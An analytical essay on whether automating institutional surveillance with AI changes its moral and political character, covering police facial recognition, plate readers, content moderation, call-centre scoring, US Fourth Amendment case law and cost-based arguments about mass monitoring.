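# Does Automating Surveillance Change Its Moral and Political Character?

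## What machines take over in institutional surveillance

Institutional surveillance is the systematic monitoring of people by a state body or a firm to manage, protect, judge or control them. It includes police filming a shopping street, benefit agencies checking claims for fraud, social media companies looking for threats in users' posts, and employers listening in on staff phone calls. The sociologist David Lyon defines it in *Surveillance* (2022) as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" for purposes such as influence, management or protection, a definition that covers care as well as control.

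Surveillance is far older than the word, which English borrowed from French in the nineteenth century. Lyon's history runs from the watchmen of ancient cities to factory foremen and the patrols of the Metropolitan Police, which Robert Peel set up in London in 1829. Street lamps, phonographs and filing systems helped these watchers see, hear and remember more, but a person still had to look at the street or read the file. AI now does much of that looking and reading. Philosophers, lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether this makes surveillance something different in kind that needs a new justification, or only more of the same. They disagree partly because the single word "watching" covers several jobs, and machines have taken over some of them much more than others.

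### The five steps

Automation means handing one or more steps of surveillance from people to machines. The philosopher Kevin Macnish (2012), in *Unblinking eyes*, sorted camera systems into manual, partially automated and fully automated ones. Most of the systems described below would be partially automated, so a finer division helps.

Collecting is taking in information about people, such as by filming a street, storing a post or recording a call. Sifting is picking out the small part that deserves a closer look. When a machine does the sifting, its signal is called an alert. Judging is working out what the item shows, for instance whether the man on the screen is the man on the wanted list, or whether a post is a threat or a joke. Deciding is choosing what to do about it, which may be nothing, and acting is carrying out that choice.

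Judging and deciding blur into each other in practice, but they can be separated. An officer may be sure that a passer-by is the woman who missed a court date and still let her take her child to school before dealing with the warrant. The officer is using discretion, which is an official's or supervisor's freedom to decide whether and how to apply a rule in a particular case.

When a machine does the sifting or judging, an institution may keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who must review or approve the machine's output before it takes effect. People who work at any step of surveillance also learn whom their institution is looking for, and some object to what they learn. They may turn to whistleblowing, in which someone inside an institution discloses wrongdoing to an overseer or the public.

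### A police camera network

In the 1990s, cameras collected the images and people did the rest of the work. In *CCTV and the Social Structuring of Surveillance*, Norris and Armstrong describe shadowing 25 operators in three British control rooms for 592 hours between May 1995 and April 1996. A system with 20 cameras captured about 43 million frames a day, far more than anyone could watch. Under the codes of practice, operators were supposed to follow people who behaved suspiciously, but neither the codes nor the training defined suspicious behaviour, so the operators made their own rules. They followed 30 per cent of their targets for crime-related reasons and 36 per cent for no obvious reason.

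One operator picked out four boys aged between ten and twelve and, at more or less the same moment, judged that they had gone into a toy shop to steal. He and a colleague kept two cameras on the case for six minutes. They saw the boys come out with nothing, followed them through town looking for bulges under their T-shirts, and lost them, still convinced that the boys were up to no good.

Live facial recognition separates those two steps. *Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2025), a British government guide, describes the procedure. Officers first draw up a watchlist of people they want to find. A camera on a van or a lamppost films passers-by, and software compares each face with the watchlist and deletes the biometric data of everyone it does not match. When it finds a likely match, it sends both pictures to an officer, who decides whether they show the same person. Immigration Enforcement's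 *IE Facial Recognition Policy* calls this human assessment of an alert "adjudication". According to a document on the UK Parliament committees' website, the officer decides whether the alert is reasonable, then whether to engage with the person, and only then what action to take, if any.

No control room could sift faces on the scale that facial recognition software does. *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough* (Elworthy, 2026) reports on Cambridgeshire Police's first use of it. Over two six-hour operations, the system scanned 56,534 faces against watchlists of just under 580 people, according to *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US* (McMillan, 2026). That is about 33 million comparisons. They produced ten alerts, nine of them real matches, so people had only ten pairs of photographs to judge.

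The Metropolitan Police fixed cameras to lampposts in Croydon, south London, and monitored the feeds remotely while officers on the ground waited to respond. The force's June 2026 press release, *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, reports 24 operations in which more than 470,000 people walked past and officers made 173 arrests. There was one false positive, an alert about someone the system was not looking for. That count leaves out wanted people whom the system missed. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the force's algorithm in 2023, the software recognised 89 per cent of the people on the watchlist, according to the government guide, so it missed roughly one in nine. The police also choose the threshold, which is how closely a face must match before the software raises an alert. Lowering it finds more wanted people but also leads officers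 to stop more of the wrong people.

Here machines collect and sift the information, and officers still carry out the other three steps. More forces are adopting this arrangement. Avon and Somerset Police (2026) planned a first deployment in Bath for 25 November 2026, with equipment borrowed from South Wales Police. But the division of steps between machines and officers can change. Stan (2026) reported in *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* that Facewatch, a company that uses cameras to look for flagged people in British shops, is due to start alerting police about four seconds after a flagged person walks in. Calling the police is already an action, and four seconds gives people in the shop little time to consider whether to take it.

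### A moderation queue and a call centre

On a social media platform, users supply the material themselves, so collecting has been automatic from the start. Other users used to do most of the sifting, by reporting posts they objected to. Reported posts went into a queue, where a paid moderator read each one and judged whether it broke the platform's written rules. The moderator then decided whether to leave the post up, remove it or suspend the account, and clicked the button to carry out the decision.

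Software can now score every post as it arrives, whether or not anyone has complained. It may remove a post with a very high score before any employee has seen it, while posts with middling scores go to the queue, where a moderator reviews them much as before. In the clear cases, a machine carries out all five steps, which is more than it does in any of the police examples.

Call centres started with a different limit. Telephone systems could record every call, but a supervisor had time to listen to only a few for each worker. The supervisor picked the calls and marked them on a scorecard, with items such as whether the worker checked the caller's identity, explained the fee and stayed polite. The supervisor then delivered a decision in person, which could be praise, retraining or a warning.

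Speech recognition can now transcribe every call, and a language model can fill in the scorecard for each, so the supervisor begins the week with a ranking and a set of flagged calls. If the supervisor still reads the transcript and talks to the worker, the supervisor is still the one who decides and acts. If the score directly determines pay or shifts, the software has taken over those steps too. Algorithmic management is the general term for using software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers.

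### Older and newer automation

Some of this machinery is decades old. It follows rules that people wrote in advance, and it works best on material in a consistent format. A number plate reader converts the image of a plate into text and checks it against a list. A keyword filter blocks any post that contains a listed word, so it blocks a news report that quotes a threat as well as the threat itself.

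The newer systems are language and vision models trained on very large collections of text and images. They can interpret unstructured material such as conversation or street video, and users can tell them in ordinary words what to look for. Facial recognition falls between these models and older rule-based systems, because it learns from examples but performs only the narrow task of matching faces.

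Flock Safety, an American company that made its name with number plate readers, now also sells tools for finding people in video. Its product page *Flock FreeForm* invites police to type a description such as "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" and review matching images from video feeds, including other agencies' cameras where those agencies share them. Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025) reported that a related search tool finds a few dozen relevant images in a few seconds. Police have used FreeForm at least hundreds of times to look for people rather than cars, according to the search data behind 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*. One search was for a "person on skateboard", and others mentioned the target's race or signs of political affiliation.

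A detective with the same description in 1995 would have had to sit through the tapes. The software now does that sifting and a little of the judging, since it also classifies people as "heavy-set" (a word from another of the searches). The officer still chooses the description, and could search for a white cap like the one that led one of Norris and Armstrong's operators to follow a black teenager through the streets. Robert Frommer, an attorney at the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, objects to officers having this freedom. Fortune (2026) reported that he wants judges to decide, through warrants, whom the police search for in Flock's data and when.

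Software also does the sifting when the material is text. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement spent $5.7 million on access to Zignal Labs, whose software scans eight billion posts a day in over a hundred languages and flags some of them for law enforcement, according to Quartz's *The AI surveillance state isn’t coming. It’s here*. The agency also budgeted for 28 full-time analysts to monitor the major platforms. That is one analyst for about every 286 million posts a day, far more than a person could sift.

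A single system can also combine the two generations. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six surveillance, policing and military systems. Police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang use one of them, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, to monitor the Uyghur minority. The platform collects data with advanced computer vision, but simple fixed rules then determine whom the police detain.

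### What would make it a difference in kind

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics* says that the "new surveillance" brought by technology may have some continuity with earlier forms, but that it has degrees of complexity and mobility that society has not faced before. This is still a claim about a difference in degree. A change is a difference in kind when it is large enough that the old justification no longer covers the practice and a new one is needed. Three tests help to tell whether a change is a difference in kind.

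1. Does the practice need a new justification, or do the reasons that people accepted for the old version still cover it?
2. Does the change shift power between watcher and watched, for instance by letting an institution learn more about people who learn nothing more about it?
3. Does the practice cross a threshold beyond which a new harm appears, one that smaller amounts of the same thing did not cause at all?

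A difference of degree alone can pass all three tests. Suppose a constable at a crossroads notices a neighbour's car go by at nine on a Tuesday morning, while cameras at every crossroads in the city record the same car for a year. Each camera sighting is like the constable's, but together they show which clinic the driver attends, where she worships and whose house she leaves in the mornings. The constable could fairly say that anyone on the street could have seen the car, but that defence fails for the cameras because nobody on the street could have seen the whole pattern. The police can look up her habits, but she cannot look up theirs. The combined record can also expose an illness, which no single sighting would have done. Adding a second constable at the same crossroads would double the watching but pass none of the tests.

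The answers may differ. A firm that scores every call instead of five a month may change its workers' position a good deal, even if the old justification, that an employer may check the quality of its service, still seems to apply. Automation can also change who or what does the watching without changing the amount of it, a possibility the crossroads example does not raise.

### Four views

People hold roughly four views on this question. Some think surveillance should be judged by its law and purpose, whoever or whatever does the watching. They consider it ethically neutral in itself, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, and right or wrong depending on its cause, means and proportionality. Others think the cost of surveillance protected people, because an institution that had to pay for every hour of human attention could afford to watch only a few people closely. A third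 group thinks machines are gentler and fairer watchers than people. *Mass surveillance a private affair* (2020) supports part of this view by arguing that automated systems that lack understanding cannot by themselves diminish anyone's privacy. A fourth group thinks surveillance staff act as a check on their superiors because they can refuse orders or make them public, and that an institution loses this check when it replaces its staff with software.

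## The view that law and purpose matter, not who watches

Suppose a bank robber escapes in a silver van, and a judge signs a warrant for one night's footage from the cameras around the bank. An analyst could watch the footage until the van appears, or software could find it in a minute. Either way, the police have the same warrant, search the same footage for the same reason and learn the same thing. For someone who judges surveillance by its legal basis and purpose, it is hard to see why the software's search would be unjustified if the analyst's was justified.

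Using people to carry out surveillance does not make it legitimate if its purpose is persecution. Slave patrols in the American South consisted entirely of people, any of whom could have chosen to ignore what they saw, and the patrols were still illegitimate. Ferguson (2021), in *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test*, writes that the arbitrary powers of slave catchers and early Southern police forces directly influenced the people who ratified the constitutional amendments after the Civil War.

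All of this depends on the machine's search being the same as a human's, with the same data, targets and use. American judges have argued for decades about when that is true.

### Better eyes and automatic switchboards

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". If a police method does not count as a search, the amendment does not apply and the police need no warrant.

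The leading case for the law-and-purpose view is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Knotts* (1983). Minnesota narcotics officers suspected a man of buying chemicals to make drugs. With the seller's consent, they hid a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a drum of chloroform that he was about to buy. They followed the drum by eye and by radio until the driver carrying it began evasive manoeuvres. The officers then stopped following by eye and lost the signal. About an hour later, a monitor in a helicopter picked it up again near a cabin in Wisconsin, where the police eventually found a drug laboratory.

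The Court held that tracking the beeper was not a search, because a driver on public roads shows anyone who looks where he is going. It said police could use devices to improve on their natural senses, as a boatswain had done with a searchlight in a 1927 case. Justice William Rehnquist answered the complaint that beepers made the police more effective by writing that the Court had "never equated police efficiency with unconstitutionality."

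Rehnquist admitted that officers relying on their eyes alone would not have found the cabin, but it was enough for him that a police car could have followed the driver all the way. He compared the beeper with an imaginary officer who never loses a car, when the real officers had lost this one. Knotts had also warned that the ruling would allow 24-hour surveillance of any citizen. Rehnquist put off that harder question, answering that if "dragnet-type" practices ever came about, there would be "time enough then" to consider whether other principles applied.

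Four years earlier, the U.S. Supreme Court had addressed automation more directly in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). After a man who had robbed a woman in Baltimore kept phoning to threaten her, the police asked the phone company, without a warrant, to record the numbers dialled from the home of a suspect, Michael Lee Smith. Smith conceded that if a human operator had connected his calls, he could not have expected the numbers to stay private. The majority declined to reach a different result just because the company had "decided to automate".

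Smith pointed out that an operator could in theory remember any number, while the equipment kept only the numbers that someone had programmed it to record. Phone companies usually did not record local calls like his, so the equipment might have kept fewer numbers than an operator could remember. The majority rejected this distinction because it did not want constitutional protection to depend on how a company billed its customers.

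*Smith* built on *United States v. Miller* (1976), in which the Court held that bank customers have no legitimate expectation of privacy in the records they share with their bank. Under the resulting rule, known as the third-party doctrine, people who voluntarily give information to a company take the risk that the company will pass it to the government. The Court later accepted similar reasoning about rubbish left out for collection and back gardens that police photographed from a plane, as the digital rights group EFF (2014) recounts. In *Carpenter* (2018) and *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), however, the Court refused to apply the doctrine to phone location records.

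Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in *Smith*, thought the doctrine wrongly assumed that people choose to take the risk, when those who need a telephone have no real choice. He also argued that the government could shrink everyone's privacy just by announcing that it would read a random sample of the mail, since people would then be on notice. This is awkward for anyone who treats "lawful" as a stand-in for "justified", because under the majority's reasoning what is lawful depends partly on what institutions have already got people used to.

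### "All lawful purposes"

In February 2026, the Pentagon applied the argument to AI after the company Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The chief Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and only wanted to use the model "for all lawful purposes" (The Washington Times, 2026). On this view, a supplier of AI should not add its own limits, just as a supplier of binoculars should not.

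Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, focused his reply on the word "lawful". Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* quotes him saying that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble such scattered data into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. He wrote that where this is legal, it is only because the law "has not yet caught up". Both men could be right, because the law may forbid something called mass surveillance while allowing an agency to buy everything it would need to carry it out.

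Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Axios that the Pentagon could reasonably want full control of its tools within the law. But he blamed much of the distrust between the two sides on the lack of clear, current rules.

### Earlier alarms

Defenders of the law-and-purpose view can point out that people have heard warnings like Amodei's before. Card indexes let a clerk pull one person's file out of thousands, wiretaps let the police listen to a conversation without entering the house, and databases combined records from separate offices. Each prompted talk of a new era. Ferguson, a law professor, sees an "almost predictable pattern of suspicion, scandals, and setbacks" after each new police technology. Defenders can argue that if ordinary law survived these technologies, it may survive AI too.

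The history of wiretaps supports only part of this. In *Olmstead* (1928), the Supreme Court held that the police could tap a phone line without a warrant because they had not trespassed on anyone's property. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, calling the tapping an unjustifiable intrusion on privacy. In *Katz* (1967), the Court adopted his view and overruled *Olmstead*. Ordinary law did cope with wiretaps, but only by changing, and the early critics were right about what needed to change.

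### Trusting the police with cameras

Ferguson sorts American responses to police technology into four "lenses". People who use the trust lens leave the police to work out good practice, because they believe the police have the expertise and want to keep the public safe. People who use the trap lens expect any new power to end up being used to control racial minorities and the poor, so they want to keep it out of police hands. Technocrats want rules, audits and democratic approval before the police start using a tool. Ferguson prefers what he calls the tyrant test, which is to assume that someone will abuse the power and to build checks on it outside the police.

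He argues that trust is the default. The United States has almost 18,000 law enforcement agencies, and he cites a count of only fourteen local governments that had passed laws to oversee investigative technology by August 2020. Rehnquist's opinion and Parnell's request both fit the trust lens because they let the people with the tool decide when to use it. The law-and-purpose view does not require that trust. Critics who use the trap lens also think that purpose matters more than machinery, but they have a much lower opinion of the purpose.

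In August 2026, Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, defended dense camera networks, including Flock Safety's number plate readers, in The Atlantic article *In Defense of Flock*. Techdirt's *Area (Atlantic) Columnist Decides *Now* Is The Time To Start Defending Flock* quotes passages from it in order to attack them. In those passages, he argues that cameras help police catch criminals, which takes some offenders off the street and deters others by making capture more certain. He cites studies of ordinary surveillance cameras that found crime fell by about 19 per cent in Medellín and 25 per cent in Stockholm's subway stations. He also thinks that cameras could make policing fairer and less severe.

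If surveillance is justified by its purpose, it matters whether it serves that purpose. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*, a libertarian reply to Lehman, reviews the studies of plate readers themselves and finds weak and mixed results. The best-designed study it describes, a working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, compared 216 places that installed Flock cameras with 3,108 that had none. Car theft may have dropped by 11 per cent, but other property crime showed no significant change. That is a real benefit, but a narrow one for a network that scans about 20 billion plates a month.

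Mike Fox of the Cato Institute, another libertarian think tank, answered Lehman on 13 August in *The Digital Panopticon* (Fox, 2026). He asks Lehman to imagine a high-resolution police camera pointed at his own front door, logging his parcels, his dog walks and the time his children leave for school. Hardly anyone would accept the camera, even though any neighbour could see these things and its purpose, preventing burglary, is a good one. Rehnquist saw nothing wrong with efficiency, but Fox argues that the Constitution was meant to make government less efficient in order to protect liberty.

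Fox's other main objection, that software makes dangerous mistakes, is weaker than it looks. One of his examples is Chrisanna Elser, a Colorado driver whom police wrongly accused of stealing a parcel. According to the Reason Foundation, a Flock camera had correctly recorded a truck like hers driving through town, but an officer treated that as proof and declined to look at the footage she offered. The Institute for Justice has documented at least 31 cases of police stopping innocent drivers because of plate-reader errors. Cameras misread the plate in only about a third of these cases, and most of the rest came from human mistakes such as entering the wrong information. Lehman could fairly answer that police made careless mistakes long before they had these cameras.

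He would find it harder to answer a case from Wisconsin. In April 2025, deputies in Brown County used Flock's network to find a man with an outstanding warrant, which was a proper purpose. The same query also showed them his repeated, legal trips to Michigan, where marijuana is legal, and they cited those trips as grounds for searching his car for drugs. A deputy who found the car by eye would not have learned about the trips.

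To limit abuse, Lehman proposes a 30-day limit on keeping data, a supervisor's approval for searches, logs of every query and penalties for misuse. This brings him somewhat closer to the technocrats. But as Reason Foundation points out, each of these safeguards would operate inside the agency doing the searching, and he does not call for a warrant. When someone on X pressed him about this, he said he was "skeptical that aggregating images of public conduct rises to a search", though he could imagine a threshold beyond which police should need a warrant, and he asked how many cameras it would take to cross it.

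### Tightening the rules

The claim that what is lawful for people is lawful for machines depends on the assumption that whoever wrote the rules was not counting on practical limits. A rule that lets the police follow any car on a public road gives them modest power when following one car takes a squad of officers. The judges who accepted the rule may never have asked whether they would also accept the police following every car.

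The law professor Orin Kerr answers the question without a new moral category. Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, begins with an imaginary "Year Zero", when neither criminals nor police have any tools and the law strikes some balance between police power and privacy. Each new tool shifts that balance, and judges change the rules to restore it. They tighten the rules if a tool makes evidence much easier for the police to get, and loosen them if it makes evidence much harder to get. Kerr calls this equilibrium adjustment and compares it to a driver using the pedal to hold a steady speed over hills.

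Kerr thinks this explains rules that otherwise look arbitrary. A year after *Knotts*, the Court ruled that police do need a warrant to monitor a beeper inside a home. Together, the two rulings leave officers about where they were before beepers, free to follow someone along the road but not into the house. When cars let smugglers move goods quickly and out of sight, judges instead expanded police power by allowing car searches without a warrant. By 2025, according to Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr was describing equilibrium adjustment as the Supreme Court's "adopted methodology" for digital evidence.

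This is probably the best defence of the law-and-purpose view, but a judge who tightens a rule because of a new tool has accepted that the old rule gave the wrong answer when applied to that tool. So a search that was lawful for an analyst is not automatically justified for a machine. The principle holds only where the machine leaves the balance roughly unchanged. The law can keep its old aim of limiting police power, but the permission that once covered the practice may no longer apply.

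It is also not obvious when a judge should adjust. Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, objects that the theory does not easily explain many of the Court's decisions and does not help with the most difficult ones. Tokson (2026), in *Fourth Amendment Law by Analogy*, a review of Kerr's later book, finds that adjustment is largely intuitive and that Kerr reserves it for technology with a truly transformative effect. Kerr, who proposed the theory, would leave number plate records and the data that agencies buy from brokers outside the Fourth Amendment, so he would not tighten the rules on the practices that worry Fox and Amodei. Courts have also split over how much of a "search" takes place when an official runs a filter through a massive database, a more basic question that Kerr takes up in an article announced in February 2026 on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog. Until judges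 settle that question, they cannot say whether the machine's search is the same size as the analyst's.

### When the law is late

Kerr argues that judges should wait until a technology has settled down, because if they rule earlier they are likely to get it wrong and to discourage legislators from acting. Their mistakes can also last, as *Olmstead* did for 39 years until *Katz*. His advice makes sense if legislators act in the meantime. Representative Tim Burchett has introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from buying or using systems like Flock's, and the Institute for Justice has drafted a model law that would generally require a warrant for plate-reader records more than 24 hours old. But Axios found few laws limiting what the government can do with AI.

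Waiting harms the people whom the police search in the meantime. Google received its first geofence warrant, a demand for data on every phone near a crime scene, in 2016, and more than 11,000 in 2020. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie* that obtaining such data is a search. Almost a year earlier, Google had changed how it stored the data and, by its own account, could no longer answer the warrants. Even a defendant who persuades the Supreme Court to overturn a precedent may not benefit, because under a 2011 ruling courts can still admit evidence that the police gathered in reasonable reliance on that precedent.

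Until the law catches up, an official who calls a search lawful may mean only that nobody has forbidden it yet. Defenders of the law-and-purpose view must then rely on purpose alone and show that the search is proportionate at the scale the machine makes possible. The search for the silver van is easy to justify. Keeping a month of every driver's movements, as Lehman's limit would allow, is harder to justify, because the police have no purpose specific to most of those drivers when the cameras record them.

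## The view that high cost protected people

Before machines could record a month of someone's movements, police had to send officers to follow that person. This took several officers for each suspect, day and night, so police forces did it rarely and only in serious cases. People who hold the cost view think that this expense limited surveillance more than the law did. *Knotts* left officers free to follow any car on a public road, but this made no difference to most drivers because no police force could afford to follow them.

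The law professor Harry Surden calls this kind of limit a structural right to privacy. Physical and technical barriers make some conduct so expensive that people are nearly as safe from it as if a statute banned it. The protection isn't written into law, so it disappears without a repeal when someone invents a cheaper method. Surden wants lawmakers to watch for this and replace the practical barrier with a legal one.

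### What it costs to follow someone

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, put prices on Surden's theory. They estimated that an FBI agent costs about $131,000 a year in pay and benefits for 2,600 hours of work, or $50 an hour. One agent on foot therefore costs $50 an hour, but the suspect may recognise the agent or slip away. For secret pursuit they assumed a "surveillance box" of five agents, placed so that one of them has a clear path whichever way the suspect turns. These are their estimates for 28 days of continuous tracking:

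| Method | Cost per hour | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $168,000 |
| Five cars, one agent in each | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| One car with a "Stingray", which imitates a phone mast | $105 | $70,560 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from the phone company | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

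The difference in cost between using five cars and using a GPS device comes almost entirely from labour. Five agents at $50 an hour each and five cars at $5 an hour each cost $275 an hour, or $184,800 over the 672 hours in 28 days. Two agents spend an hour attaching a GPS device and another hour removing it, which costs $200 in pay, and the monthly service fee brings the total to $240. The device does the same job for 1/770 of the cost, and once it is on the car, another day of tracking takes no extra labour.

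Bankston and Soltani derive a rule of thumb from these figures. If a new technique costs at most a tenth as much as the old one, it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the Fourth Amendment should apply. A beeper makes car pursuit only about 2.6 times cheaper, so under this rule the police in *Knotts* needed no warrant. GPS tracking is about 295 times cheaper than following a beeper, so the police would need one.

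The savings also let the FBI follow more people at once. When the Supreme Court ruled on GPS tracking in 2012, the bureau had about 3,000 devices in use. To follow that many people secretly without the devices, it would have needed 15,000 agents on duty around the clock, more than the 13,785 it employed.

### From four weeks to two hours

The 2012 case was *United States v. Jones*, in which federal agents attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked the car for 28 days. All nine Justices agreed that this was a search. The majority relied on the agents' physical trespass. But five Justices, in two concurring opinions, thought that tracking the driver for that long violated his expectation of privacy even though he was on public roads.

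Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four of the justices, based his argument on cost. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team and several vehicles, and only an unusually important investigation could have justified the expense. He thought short-term tracking was acceptable because people expect that others may notice them on a single drive, but he saw month-long tracking differently because they don't expect anyone to catalogue every drive. He did not say how long was too long, only that the agents had passed that point before the four weeks were up. Justice Sonia Sotomayor was more worried than Alito about short-term tracking, because even one trip to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer can reveal something private.

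In *Carpenter* (2018), a majority of the Court adopted this reasoning. Police investigating robberies at Radio Shack shops had obtained a suspect's phone location records from wireless carriers without a warrant. About 101 times a day, the records placed his phone within an area of an eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It repeated Alito's point about expense and added that phone records let police look into the past. Police with a GPS device have to choose a suspect before they start tracking, but phone companies have already tracked everyone, so police can choose the suspect afterwards and look up where he was. Hourly prices don't capture this difference, because no number of officers could have gone back and followed him.

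That difference became decisive in the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Chatrie* on 29 June 2026. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Camera footage showed him apparently talking on a phone, but the police could not identify him, so they obtained a warrant for Google's data on phones within 150 metres of the building. Google first produced anonymous data on 19 users who were in that area during the hour around the robbery. The police picked nine of them and received two hours of their movements, including those outside the area. They then asked for the names of three users, one of whom was Okello Chatrie. Google's records were far more precise than those in *Carpenter*, giving a phone's position about every two minutes to within some 20 metres.

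Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five Justices, held that police conduct a search whenever they obtain such data, even if the data cover only two hours. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but reasoned that the data were Chatrie's property. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

The ruling supports the cost view only in part. At Bankston and Soltani's prices, using five cars to follow one man for two hours costs $550, which any police force could afford. Alito himself dissented, partly because he thought two hours of movements don't give the police a full picture of someone's life. Kagan answered that the police had picked their two hours afterwards, from a database that covered hundreds of millions of people. To get the same information using officers, a force would have had to follow everyone in advance. This is still an argument about what used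 to be impractical. But Kagan also rejected the idea that protection begins only when an intrusion "goes too far". An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still carried out a search, even though it took almost no effort.

### Reading what the machines collect

Bankston and Soltani estimated the cost of collecting data but not of reviewing it. Reviewing a car's route on a map takes little time, but listening to recorded conversations takes at least as long as the conversations did.

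Schneier, in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, uses the example of a private detective to distinguish surveillance from spying. A detective hired for surveillance reports where someone went, whom she met and what she bought. A detective hired to spy puts a bug in her home and reports what she said. (Lyon's definition of surveillance covers both.) The internet made surveillance cheap enough to do to everyone, because phones, payment cards and apps record these facts automatically. Spying stayed expensive because, even if a government hacked a phone, someone still had to make sense of the conversations. Keyword filters were crude and easy to evade.

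A language model can summarise an hour-long meeting in a page or sort millions of conversations by topic. A government with the recordings could use it to find out who is planning to attend a protest. The government could also map an organisation by looking for someone who gives similar instructions to several people, then tracing who those people pass them on to. Schneier concedes that the models miss important things and get others wrong, but he argues that people do too, and that an agency can run millions of copies of a model. The internet had already automated collecting, and these models automate sifting and much of the judging, which institutions once had to pay people to do.

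Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, extends the argument to records that reveal little on their own. He warns that AI can combine "scattered, individually innocuous data" about anyone, and about vast numbers of people at once. Suppose one company records where a phone spends each night, another records which websites its owner reads, and a third records which meetings she has signed up for. An analyst could match these records for one suspect in a few days, but no agency could have done it by hand for a whole country. Each record was therefore harmless partly because nobody had time to connect it with the others.

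Ordinary databases have long been able to join records that share a name or an account number. AI can also link material without a shared label, such as a nickname in a post or a face in a photograph. The statement describes this capability but gives no example of an agency that has used it on a population. It adds that the intelligence agencies themselves have acknowledged that buying such records raises privacy concerns.

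### The price of watching every camera

In 2010, when *Jones* was before an appeals court, Judge Douglas Ginsburg wrote that for cameras to track someone as closely as a GPS device does, the police would need a very dense network of them, "plus the manpower to piece the photographs together" (quoted in Simmons 2013, *Ending the Zero-Sum Game*). Many cameras are now in place, and a model can piece the photographs together.

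In March 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, estimated the cost of using AI to monitor cameras across the whole United States. He assumed a model would process one frame from each camera every ten seconds, or 3,153,600 frames per camera a year. AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text or image data. At 1,000 tokens a frame and 10 cents per million tokens, each camera would cost about $315 a year, and 100 million cameras would cost about $31.5 billion a year.

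A person paid $20 an hour to watch one feed all year would cost $175,200, about 556 times as much as the model. Control-room staff can watch several screens at once. If each person covered 16 feeds, the cost would fall to $10,950 a feed, still about 35 times the model's price. Recruiting enough people would be harder than paying them, since covering all the cameras at this rate would take about 27 million people, each working 2,000 hours a year.

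This comparison favors the model, because a person watches moving pictures and a pickpocket needs less than ten seconds. At one frame a second, the model would cost about $3,150 a camera. A person watching 16 feeds would cost only 3.5 times as much per camera, which falls short of Bankston and Soltani's tenfold test. But that person would also miss a great deal.

Patel's sum also leaves out several expenses:

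- **Access to the feeds.** Shops and householders own many of the cameras, so an agency would have to buy access, persuade the owners or compel them, and then transmit the video.
- **Output tokens.** The $315 pays for the model to take in the pictures, but not to write anything about them. If output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, a note of 100 tokens on each frame would add 40 per cent.
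- **Storage.** An agency that wanted to search the past would have to keep the notes, and probably the video too.
- **Follow-up.** If each camera produced one alert a day and someone paid $20 an hour spent a minute on it, checking the alerts would cost about $12 billion a year.

The cost of running the model is falling quickly. Patel expects the price of a given level of AI ability to drop tenfold each year, which would bring the bill to about $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. At that rate, it would have dropped to about $5.6 billion, or $56 a camera, by December 2026. Even analyzing one frame a second would then cost about $560 a camera, roughly a twentieth of what a person watching 16 feeds costs per camera. The tenfold rate is a rough assumption, but the model was already cheaper than the human watcher before any fall in price.

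Wages do not fall this way, so by December, paying people to check the alerts would cost more than twice as much as having the model watch the cameras. Cost would still limit how many people an agency could question or arrest, but no longer how many it could watch.

Patel concludes that once the technical capacity exists, only a political expectation protects Americans from an authoritarian surveillance state. He underrates the courts when he writes that people have no Fourth Amendment protection for data they share with companies, a claim that was already too broad after *Carpenter*. But *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* concerned phones, which people carry into homes and doctors' offices. Neither case settles whether police need a warrant to use a model to monitor cameras on a public street.

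### Where to put the line

Bankston and Soltani admit that a tenfold threshold is "somewhat arbitrary", and they don't explain why a technique that is nine times cheaper should be harmless. A rule that compares each method with the one before it also misses gradual change. Five successive improvements, each making tracking three times cheaper, would together make it 243 times cheaper without triggering the rule.

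Cost can also be a poor guide to what the police learn. A Stingray costs about as much to operate as a beeper, so it passes the tenfold test. But a beeper follows one object, while a Stingray collects information about nearby phones, including those of people nobody suspects. Bankston and Soltani accept that using a Stingray to locate someone inside a home could still be a search, but they base this on the Court's older ruling on beepers in homes, not on cost.

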